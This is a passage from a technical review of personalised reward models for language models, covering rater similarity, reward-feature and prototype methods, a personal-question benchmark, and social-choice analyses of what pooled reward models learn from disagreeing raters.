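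Choosing a similar rater mattered much more than having the person's own judgments. For PhD 1, a model trained on PhD 2's ratings was 20 points more accurate than one trained on Claude Haiku's. Part of this gap may come from the input, since the models trained on human ratings saw only the request and the idea, while those trained on language models' ratings also saw a literature review. But input cannot explain why the model trained on Terra's ratings was 13 points more accurate for PhD 1 than the one trained on Haiku's, because both saw the same material.

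All the reward models in this experiment predict from the text, so the experiment does not compare text with other people's ratings as predictors. The data would allow that comparison because every rater scored every idea, but with only two raters, it would mostly measure how much those two happen to agree.

Gu and colleagues then used the reward models to train idea generators. The two PhD researchers preferred ideas from their own generator to ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Neither result is clearly different from chance. Neither researcher compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from the other's, which would have shown whether the small differences between their reward models affected the ideas.

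### Past judgments or demographics?

Developers often know a rater's age or country before they have any judgments from that person. If people with the same background judged alike, developers could use this information in place of rater similarity and solve the cold-start problem for new raters.

The most direct comparison of background and past behaviour comes from a Prolific study, although it concerns how people judge answers rather than which answer they pick. The study sorted judgments into three styles: the winner was better on nearly everything (42% of cases), the choice depended on some qualities while the others were tied (41%), or the winner was worse on at least one quality (17%). People who had used a finer version of one of these styles were 2.7 times as likely as chance to use it again, even when the topic and the AI models were different. The three styles were almost unrelated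 to demographics, with an association of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A rater's past behaviour also helped predict whether they would choose a winner or call a tie. Without that history, a predictor ranked a randomly chosen decisive judgment above a randomly chosen tie 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the history raised this to between 65% and 70%. Predicting ties is of little use to an ordinary reward model, because its training data usually contain only winners and losers.

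Prolific's headline claim is that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but its detailed results give that figure for how much people wrote in their optional comments. Prolific also says that demographics hardly affect which model an individual prefers, but it does not publish an accuracy figure for predicting the winner from demographics alone.

Small differences between groups can matter in aggregate even when they barely help predict one person's choice. Suppose 52% of British raters and 48% of American raters prefer one AI model to another. A developer who knew a person's country could predict their choice correctly only 52% of the time, but the difference would be clear across 10,000 raters from each country. Prolific finds this pattern, with some models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

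In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* compares demographic groups using rater vectors. To build each vector, it uses a language model to calculate how unexpected each of the rater's labels is, then summarises these scores by their three quartiles, the values that divide them into four equal parts. Raters can be compared this way even if they have judged none of the same messages.

The language model also gets a vector, based on "ghost predictions", cases where it chose a label that no human rater had given. The program then finds the quarter of raters whose vectors are most similar to the model's. If demographics made no difference, about 25% of each group should fall in that quarter. When the researchers built the model's vector from three other datasets, the share was lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, at about 22%, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania,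 at about 29%.

*The Ghost Annotator* interprets this as a robust sign that language models are poorly aligned with certain groups. But the differences are small. With 169 people in the sub-Saharan African group, chance alone would often produce a share between 18% and 32%. The result was nearly identical for four language models and all three datasets, but the twelve comparisons are not independent because they all use the same human raters. When the model's vector came from the same dataset as the raters, the share for the sub-Saharan African group ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the language model.

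The vectors also don't measure the kind of rater similarity that collaborative filtering needs. A very strict moderator and a very lenient one could surprise the language model equally often and receive the same vector, even if they disagreed on every message. To find out whether past judgments or demographics predict better, a developer would have to hide some of each person's labels and predict them both ways. The dataset with the demographic groups would suit this test because it has 4,554 messages with an average of 32 raters each, but *The Ghost Annotator* does not use it to predict individual labels.

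## How can a reward model use rater similarity when every answer is new?

A reward model can apply rater similarity to a new answer by splitting the prediction into two parts. It learns from all raters' judgments which features of an answer matter to people, and it learns how much each feature matters to each rater. The features come from the text, so the model can score an answer that nobody has judged. In simulations, this approach predicts preferences much better than a pooled reward model, but there is little evidence yet that it does so for human raters.

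### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write rater u's score for an answer y to a prompt x as:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of feature values that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer, and w_u is the rater vector, with one weight for each feature. As in matrix factorisation, the score is the sum of each feature value times its weight, but the item vector now comes from the text instead of from ratings of the item. Barreto and colleagues named their version the reward-feature model (RFM). The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a prediction:

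P(u prefers A to B) = σ(w_u · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)))

Suppose there are only two features, brevity and warmth. Ana's weights are 1 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, and Chloe's are 0.5 and 2. Nobody has judged these two answers before:

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Ana's score | Chloe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Ana's score for A is 1.5 higher than her score for B, so the model gives her an 82% chance of choosing A. Chloe's score for A is 1 lower than her score for B, so her chance of choosing A is 27%. A pooled model must use the same weights for both. With the average of their weights (0.75 and 1.25), A scores only 0.25 higher than B, and the model gives each of them a 56% chance of choosing A. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a similar case,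 in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and a pooled model scores the two about equally.

The text shows that A is shorter and B is warmer, and the rater vectors show how much Ana and Chloe care about brevity and warmth. Suppose Eve's first few judgments give her a vector close to Ana's. The model will predict that Eve chooses A, although neither she nor Ana has seen the pair. The model can do this because it gets the new answers' feature values from their text. If it didn't also use the other raters' judgments, it would have to work out from Eve's few judgments which of the thousands of numbers in a language model's representation matter to her.

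The text also links raters who have no comparisons in common. If Ana chooses the shorter answer in one comparison and Ben does so in another, the model can detect the similarity, because it measures brevity the same way for both. Using the text avoids a problem with matrix factorisation, which cannot determine whether two raters are alike or opposite when each comparison has only one rater.

Rater vectors can still be misleading about which raters are similar. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and point out that different sets of vectors and features can give identical predictions. For example, dividing every answer's brevity by 10 and multiplying every rater's brevity weight by 10 changes no scores, but it raises the cosine similarity between Ana's and Chloe's vectors from 0.65 to 0.95, where 1 means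 the vectors point the same way. Shenfeld and colleagues limit this freedom by penalising large rater vectors. A safer way to compare two raters is to count how often their vectors predict the same choice on real pairs of answers.

### Learning what raters disagree about

To train an RFM, a developer records an anonymous rater ID with each judgment. Training then adjusts the language model that computes the features, along with the weights of the rater who made the judgment, to make the recorded choices more probable. The developer doesn't have to name the features in advance, and they need not match any idea as simple as brevity. But the developer must choose how many features to use. If there are too few, the model misses some tastes, and if there are too many, it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater.

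Barreto and colleagues tested whether the features need to come from a model that distinguishes between raters. They kept the 1,024 features of a trained pooled model and fitted new weights to ten judgments from each new rater. This scored 62.9%, compared with 62.6% for the unchanged pooled model and 70.5% for an RFM with 32 features and the same ten judgments. The gain over the pooled model was probably small because opposite preferences cancel out in pooled training, so the model doesn't learn features that capture what people disagree about. But 1,024 weights are harder to fit to ten judgments than 32, which may explain part of the gap between this method and the RFM.

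Fitting features and weights together can be unstable, because each depends on the other. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start with a table of raters and pairs of answers and apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting a table into row vectors and column vectors. This gives a first estimate of each rater's vector from the pattern of agreement, without using the text. They then refine the estimate while training a network to compute the features from the text. Because the first step is collaborative filtering, the training data must include several raters' judgments of the same pairs.

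*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that every rater is a mixture of a few typical raters, or prototypes. Suppose one prototype has weights of 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and another has weights of 0 and 2. A rater who is 70% the first and 30% the second has weights of 1.4 and 0.6. The program has to learn only the percentages for each rater, but it can represent only raters who fall between the prototypes. No mixture of these two gives a negative weight, so PAL would misrepresent a rater who dislikes short answers, however many judgments that rater gave. If every rater matched one prototype exactly, PAL would amount to a separate model for each group of raters.

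One version of PAL gives each rater an ideal point and scores an answer by how close it is to that point. This suits a rater who likes medium-length answers, whereas a fixed weight on brevity would always give the highest score to either the shortest answer or the longest. The other version lets each prototype's preferences depend on the prompt, so the same prototype could favour brevity for factual questions and warmth for personal ones.

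### Finding a new rater's weights

Once the features are fixed, a program can find a new rater's weights by logistic regression, which picks the weights that make the rater's choices most probable. This is much easier than learning the features, because the program can't get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. RFM and PReF, the method from Shenfeld and colleagues, both find a new rater's weights this way.

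PReF also chooses which questions to ask. Suppose Ana has judged five pairs of equally warm answers that differ by 1 in brevity, and her choices were almost evenly split. When choices are this close, each pair adds about 0.25 to a measure of the information gathered about her brevity weight. If the measure starts at 0.1 for every weight, it is now 1.35 for brevity and still 0.1 for warmth. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of this measure, so it is 0.86 for brevity and 3.16 for warmth. The best next question therefore compares two equally long answers that differ in warmth, which PReF has a language model write. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights.

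Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the regression with a second network that estimates the rater's vector from a few of their judgments. The reward model then uses this vector to score answers. VPL does not need to fit anything for a new rater, but the network must first learn from earlier raters how to infer taste from judgments. CoPL instead builds the new vector by averaging the vectors of existing raters who made similar choices.

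The simplest approach is to put a rater's past judgments into a language model's prompt and have it predict the next one. Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten judgments and two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models did no better than chance for synthetic raters with arbitrary tastes, such as liking adverbs. For a synthetic rater who always chose the more helpful answer, Gemini scored 63% with no examples and 62% with ten. It seems to have applied its own standard rather than using the examples. Newer models may do better.

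Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained models specifically for this task. For each of a rater's past comparisons, the simplified model in their proofs subtracts the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's, then averages the results. It uses a fixed matrix, learned from earlier raters, to convert this average into a prediction for a new pair.

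They prove that this model can remain wrong about some new raters even with unlimited judgments. The problem is that choices level off as preferences get stronger. Take pairs of answers that differ by 1 in brevity and in nothing else:

| Rater's weight for brevity | Chance of choosing the shorter answer | Average choice (+1 for shorter, −1 for longer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
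| 4 | 98% | 0.96 |

Doubling the weight doesn't double the average, so no fixed matrix is right for more than one of these raters.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen raters from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only this simplified model. Applying the sigmoid function in reverse recovers the weights from the percentages in the table, turning 73% back into 1 and 98% back into 4. Logistic regression does this, so RFM and PReF avoid the problem if they have good features and enough judgments.

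Their solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. In their model of decision-making, dividing the average choice by twice the average response time gives exactly the gap between the two scores. But this requires averaging over several people with the same preferences, so the developer must already have found similar raters. Raters would also spend much of the response time reading the AI answers, which would make it a noisier signal than it is for simple choices.

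### More raters or more judgments from each?

Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's average error on its training judgments can be from its average error across the population. If m raters give n judgments each, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is no larger than:

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. V_within is how much the error varies among one rater's judgments, and V_between is how much the average error varies from rater to rater. Only V_within is divided by n. More judgments from the same people therefore can't fix the problem that those people may not represent everyone else. For illustration, suppose V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01. With a probability of 95%, the limits are:

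| Raters | Judgments from each | Total judgments | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.084 |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.084 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

With 40 raters, about as many as InstructGPT had, collecting unlimited judgments from each would be hardly better than collecting 250 from each. Recruiting 1,000 raters for ten judgments each would cut the limit by almost nine tenths with the same total of 10,000 judgments.

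For a fixed total number of judgments, the bound is lowest when every judgment comes from a different person. Collecting only one judgment per person would be a bad way to train an RFM, though, because one judgment reveals almost nothing about a rater's weights. To apply the bound to new raters, Barreto and colleagues assume that the program can collect extra judgments from each person to fit the weights, and the total excludes these. It is more realistic to read the bound as a reason to recruit as many raters as possible while still getting enough judgments from each to estimate their taste.

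Chen and colleagues reach a compatible result for a simplified version of PAL. One part of their bound on the error for a new rater shrinks as the number of training raters grows. The other part is proportional to √(K / n), where K is the number of prototypes and n is the number of judgments from the new rater, so doubling the prototypes doubles the judgments needed from each new rater. The first part is small only if the number of training raters is much larger than the square of the length of the text representation. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, that means well over a million raters, far more than Prolific's 23,707 participants. Both bounds are more useful for showing what reduces error than for deciding how many raters to hire.

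### How much better than a pooled model?

The published tests differ in their raters and tasks, so their results don't show which method is best:

| Method | Whose choices | Judgments used per rater | Accuracy | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | Synthetic raters who like or dislike 13 text features | 10 | 70.5% | 62.6% |
| RFM | The same | 30 | 76.6% | 62.6% |
| PAL | Synthetic raters who prefer long or short summaries | 10 | 91.6% | 55.4% |
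| VPL | Synthetic raters who each judge by one quality | 2 to 8 | 61.5% | No figure |
| In-context model with response times | People choosing between foods | 16 | 70.5% | No figure |

Barreto and colleagues tested RFM on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and AI answers. Each synthetic rater liked or disliked each of 13 features, including the answer's length and its share of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total. They trained the model on 60 of these raters and tested it on 500 others. Its accuracy was 54.8% with one judgment from a new rater and 58.9% with five, both below the pooled model's accuracy. Shrinkage towards the average might help here too.

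Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF needed five judgments to beat a standard reward model on users simulated by language models. PReF may have needed so few because it chooses informative questions, but the simulated users may also have been easier to predict.

PAL gained 36 percentage points on the same kind of easy task as CoPL's test on Reddit summaries, where a single judgment can reveal whether a rater prefers short or long summaries. The best earlier personalised method scored only 55.3% on new raters, but it could not adapt to them, so it is unfair to compare it with a method that had ten of their judgments.

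VPL's 61.5% comes from four synthetic raters who each judged by one of the four qualities used to test CoPL. The same four raters supplied the training data, so the test included no new raters. RFM scored 61.6% in a similar test. Both scores are close to those of CoPL's text models for the true groups, so a better rater vector would probably not help much here either. However, the CoPL scores come from different pairs.

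Barreto and colleagues also used publicly available reward models as raters, 8 on UltraFeedback and 10 on a second dataset. These models learned from human judgments, so their preferences are more realistic than a preference for adverbs. RFM matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases after 50 judgments from a reward model it had not seen. But the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. This favours a personalised model, because it removes the pairs on which a pooled model does best.

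Human judgments are weaker evidence for rater vectors. PAL predicted people's choices between AI-generated images with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, the best earlier model. But PAL beat the earlier models even with a single prototype, which gives every rater the same preferences, so the improvement doesn't depend on knowing the rater. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge alike because the strict rubrics used to collect such data lead them to apply the rubric's criteria instead of their own. The finding fits Dong and colleagues' result for human judgments of Reddit summaries.

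In the most encouraging human evaluation, people preferred PReF's personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. However, answers optimised for someone else's preferences might also beat the default. A direct test of personalisation would compare answers made for the person with those made for someone else.

The food result comes from 42 people, who each made between 60 and 200 choices. Each option was a pair of foods, from which the participant would receive one at random. With 16 past choices from people outside the training group, using response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. The features came from the participants' own earlier ratings of the foods. A reward model has no equivalent ratings for a new AI answer, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with features computed from text.

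### A benchmark of personal questions

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify what a particular person wants from an answer. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of points that the user wants the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. A reward model is correct if it picks the answer that followed the rubric.

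Gemini 3 Flash also had the best scores in the paper without the rubric, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society, even though it had no information about the user. When Ma and colleagues gave it the rubric and the user's profile, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. The rubric therefore settles almost every pair, but this doesn't show that a model could work out the rubric from the user's history. The highest score possible with only the history is unknown.

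Ma and colleagues attribute the 76% score to the overlap between what individuals want and what makes an answer good in general. It can't come from personalisation, because it was achieved without any knowledge of the user. For example, one rubric requires advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people with that problem would probably find useful. The answers that avoided the rubrics were also somewhat worse overall. Human annotators rated their helpfulness 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the others.

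The same question never appears with two users who want opposite things, so a reward model could raise its score by getting better at guessing what most people who ask a question want, without learning anything about individuals. In the example with Ana and Chloe, by contrast, no single prediction can be right for both.

Differences in style between the two kinds of answer seem to be a smaller problem. Classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common function words, could tell the two kinds apart with 61% to 65% accuracy. But when Ma and colleagues paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so their accuracy probably did not depend on the exact wording.

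The benchmark also only weakly predicts how useful a reward model is for producing personalised answers. Ma and colleagues used the same six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model with PPO. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation with the quality of the resulting answers of 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models they could easily be due to chance. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second in both uses.

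The benchmark doesn't test rater similarity as RFM, PAL or VPL would use it. A user's profile contains past questions and descriptions of their situation, with no judgments of answers, so there is nothing from which to fit a rater vector in the usual way. Ma and colleagues had to change the methods to fit. Their version of PAL predicts a user's mixture of prototypes from five recent posts, and their version of VPL reads the profile as text. They trained these models on different data, from a website where people compare AI answers, and used a language model to write a profile of each person from their past questions. The ranges below cover the three topics:

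| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without profile | 69.0–71.2% | 57.5–60.9% |
| VPL, with profile | 55.5–57.4% | 62.7–70.5% |
| PAL, with profile | 50.7–56.4% | 52.0–57.3% |

The ordinary model built on the smaller Llama beat every personalised method on all three topics. It may not be a true pooled model, because an appendix says the version without a profile still receives some context about the user. Results also changed a lot between the two sizes of Llama, which suggests that they depend heavily on the details of training. The low scores for PAL and VPL come from altered versions that use a written profile, so they don't show how well the original methods would learn from a person's past judgments.

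## What does a reward model learn when differing raters are pooled?

A reward model trained on pooled ratings gives each answer one score even when raters disagree, so it combines their preferences much as a voting rule does. Under idealised conditions, it ranks answers by Borda count, which can put an answer first even when a majority of raters prefers another answer to it.

### Three answers and two groups of raters

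Suppose that 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher, and the developer collects equally many judgments on each pair. The table shows how often each answer wins:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
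| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A beats each rival by 55 to 45, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. But B has the most wins in total, because everyone prefers it to C, and the pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. If C's score is 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. They give these predictions:

| Pair | Raters who choose the first answer | Pooled model's prediction |
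|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three percentages. To match the first two, A's score would have to be 0.2 above both B's and C's. B and C would then have equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C. In the best fit, the errors for each answer cancel out. For example, the model underestimates A's win rate against B by 18 percentage points and overestimates its win rate against C by the same amount.

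This cancellation explains why B comes first. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When all answers are compared with the same mix of rivals, a higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins has the highest score.

### The Borda count

In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. With 100 voters, A would get 110 points, B 145 and C 45. These are the totals from the first table multiplied by 100, because a candidate's points on each ballot equal the number of rivals ranked below it.

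Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the link holds in general. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that raters prefer it to the other answers. Their theorem states that a pooled model scores one answer above another exactly when its Borda count is higher, under these conditions:

- The developer has unlimited comparisons, on pairs chosen uniformly at random.
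- The model can give any answer any score.
- The training loss includes a penalty on large scores. Without it, an answer that won every comparison would need an infinite score.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) derives a corresponding result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not train a separate reward model.

Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly. One network scores the answers to every prompt, so it can't set each score independently. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds, citing Dai and Fleisig, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast range of answers, and the model itself changes while developers collect data. The theorem also covers only the order of the scores, but their sizes matter because training the language model weighs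 the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### A fair compromise or a choice no majority wanted?

Whether B is a good choice depends on how much raters care, which their choices don't reveal. Here are two sets of values that would produce the same judgments:

| Case | Value of A, B, C to the 55% | Value of A, B, C to the 45% | Average value of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
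| B is a close second for the majority | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.95, 0.23 |
| B is a distant second for the majority | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.73, 0.33, 0.23 |

If B is a close second, choosing it over A is a fair compromise, because each majority rater loses 0.1 and each minority rater gains 1. If B is a distant second, the pooled model still picks it, although it is worth less than half as much as A on average. In that case, a simple majority vote on each of the three pairs would have ordered them all correctly, so the mistake comes from the Borda count.

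Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use anonymous comparisons to rank options by their average value across raters, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extended this result to raters who choose with some randomness. Pooling discards the rater's identity, and a single choice doesn't record how strongly the rater felt.

With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, which can also ignore strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of users lose 0.1 from the information and 20% gain 1, users gain 0.12 on average, but the majority votes against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also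 warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it favours people with the most extreme views.

Pooling may also favour bland answers, but in an example from Shirali and colleagues, its larger failure is that it scores answers nearly equally when their average values differ. Three equally common types of rater judge summaries. One type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another swaps the values for long and short, and the last values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. The pooled model ranks medium summaries first, but scores them only 0.01 higher because they win just 50.3% of their comparisons.

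The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 55% who prefer A falsely ranked C above B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but people rating a product they use might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues observed the effects of pooling in a dataset of human judgments where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

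| Judgments used for training | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness. It preferred the harmful answer half as often as the helpfulness model did, but still nearly seven times as often as the harmlessness model. These raters had different instructions and not necessarily different tastes, but a pooled model treats both kinds of difference the same way.

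### Changing the winner by changing the pairs

B's lead over A comes entirely from comparisons with C. If raters rarely see C, B loses that advantage. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool in which a share c of the answers are C. An answer that meets itself counts as half a win. A does 5 points better than B against the rivals A and B, and 45 points worse against C, so its lead is:

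0.05 × (1 − c) − 0.45 × c

This is positive when c is below 0.10. The pooled model therefore ranks A first if C makes up 5% of the pool and B first if C makes up a third, even though each rater's preferences are the same in both cases. Collecting more judgments from the same pool would not help. Adding near-copies of C would have the same effect as drawing C more often.

AI systems write most of the answers that raters compare. If a newer system rarely produces answers like C, raters' judgments of its answers could reverse the order of A and B.

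Shirali and colleagues tested how often the mix of options being compared affects the result, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups valued each survey option, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The respondents did not make pairwise comparisons, so these figures depend on the model used to estimate the values. The researchers also searched for mixes that would change the result, and these may not resemble the ones developers use.

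The same issue affects Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. This could change the ranking, but they did not measure whether it has.

### How much average welfare can pooling lose?

Much of the theory evaluates a method by users' average utility, meaning how much they value the answers they get. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies this with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Under that theorem, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both rank gambles consistently, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Shirali and colleagues also use the average, but they call the choice a social and policy question because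 a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio named distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained system

A distortion of 2 means that users get half the utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Each user chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, which multiplies the gap between that user's utilities for the answers by a reliability number β, the same for everyone. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

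Even a perfect method can't avoid some distortion if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose that 19% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β = 4.6, the minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses it about 39% of the time, so together they choose it in half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly, because each user values the other answers equally. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other answers, although its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

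Gölz and colleagues proved that the worst-case distortion for any method with this kind of data is at least:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 4.6, this is about 2.34. They proved that the worst case for a pooled reward model is higher than this but at most its square, about 5.5, if training can move the AI system as far from its starting point as necessary.

A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the lower limit of 2.34. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the guarantee still holds under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, if the benchmark is the best system that moves no further. The method has a better worst case but doesn't always give a better result. In the three-answer example, it always picks A, which is the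 best choice if B is a distant second for the majority. But if B is a close second, A provides only 58% of the average value that B would.

The penalty can make pooled reward models much worse. Gölz and colleagues constructed a case with a popular answer, C, that appears in nearly all comparisons but that the AI system can hardly ever write, so training mostly chooses between A and B. With β = 4.6, their construction can look like this:

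| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A's average value is 0.21 and B's is 0.04, and A wins 70% of their direct comparisons. But B beats C slightly more often than A does (4.9% against 4.6%), so the pooled model scores B higher if nearly all comparisons involve C. The worst-case loss grows exponentially with β.

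With these numbers, C would have to make up more than 98% of the answers drawn for comparison, while the AI system itself almost never wrote it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the compared answers come from the starting model. They show that ordinary training has no good general guarantee, but not that losses are large in practice.

Shirali and colleagues trained reward models on simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. The model trained on pooled judgments ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the raters' average reward. When they kept only the judgments shared by all three types of rater, the figure rose to 93.9%.

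Using only unanimous judgments works because the odds multiply. If one type favours A by 4 to 1 and another favours B by 2 to 1, unanimous choices favour A by 4 to 2. Multiplying odds is the same as adding score gaps, so the developer can recover the average score from these choices. However, the developer must know each rater's type and discard every judgment on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no method of this kind can use the discarded judgments and still be guaranteed to find the right average.

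A small average loss can hide larger losses for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person. They compared Nash learning pooled across the whole population with a method that could treat six overlapping groups differently, where the groups were defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.28 with pooled Nash learning, 1.08 with the group method, and 1.12 with random serving of the four coffees. Pooled training raised the population's average welfare but made several groups worse off than random choice.

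In a parallel test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Pooled Nash learning had a distortion of 1.36 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.74 for random choice, partly because two answers were wrong and few of the simulated people liked them. Pooling is more useful when some answers are bad by almost everyone's standards. Neither test included an ordinary pooled reward model.

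*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the loss in terms of individual sources of training data. After pooled training, giving slightly more weight to some sources would raise average welfare, while giving slightly more to others would lower it. These effects cancel on average, but with the best possible weights, each effect would be zero.

### When pooling helps or does no harm

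Most of these theorems assume unlimited data, so they don't show the main advantage of pooling, which is smaller sampling error. With 100 judgments on a pair, the share of raters who choose A has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Splitting the raters into five equal groups raises this maximum to about 11 points in each group. Overlapping groups make the problem worse, since ten yes-or-no traits can produce 1,024 combinations.

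Pooling also reduces the effect of raters' mistakes. If raters share a preference but each independently gets 30% of judgments wrong, the majority of 25 raters is right 98% of the time. In Choi and colleagues' simulation, the pooled model did better than the model with rater vectors on pairs where both groups preferred the same answer.

Pooling does not harm the ranking if all raters would put the answers in the same order, even if they differ in how noisy their choices are and how much better they think one answer is than another. If everyone thinks A is better than B, each rater is more likely to choose A over any given third answer than to choose B over it, so A has the higher Borda count. This holds for any mix of answers, as long as the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from that mix.

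The sizes of the scores can still be wrong. Suppose three answers have true scores of 6, 3 and 0, half of the raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the other half choose at random. The pooled model ranks the answers correctly, but neighbouring scores are about 0.7 apart instead of 3. Training would then push the AI system less strongly towards the best answer, unless the developer also reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

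Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling can also be harmless when raters disagree about the order. The pooled model ranks answers by average value if raters' departures from each answer's average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same or nearly the same distribution. But a rater who likes one short answer more than most people do will probably like the next one more too, so the departures aren't independent. If they were independent across all answers, a rater's past departures could not help predict the next one, and rater similarity would be useless. Evidence that similarity helps therefore suggests that pooling may give the wrong order, though it doesn't prove that it will.

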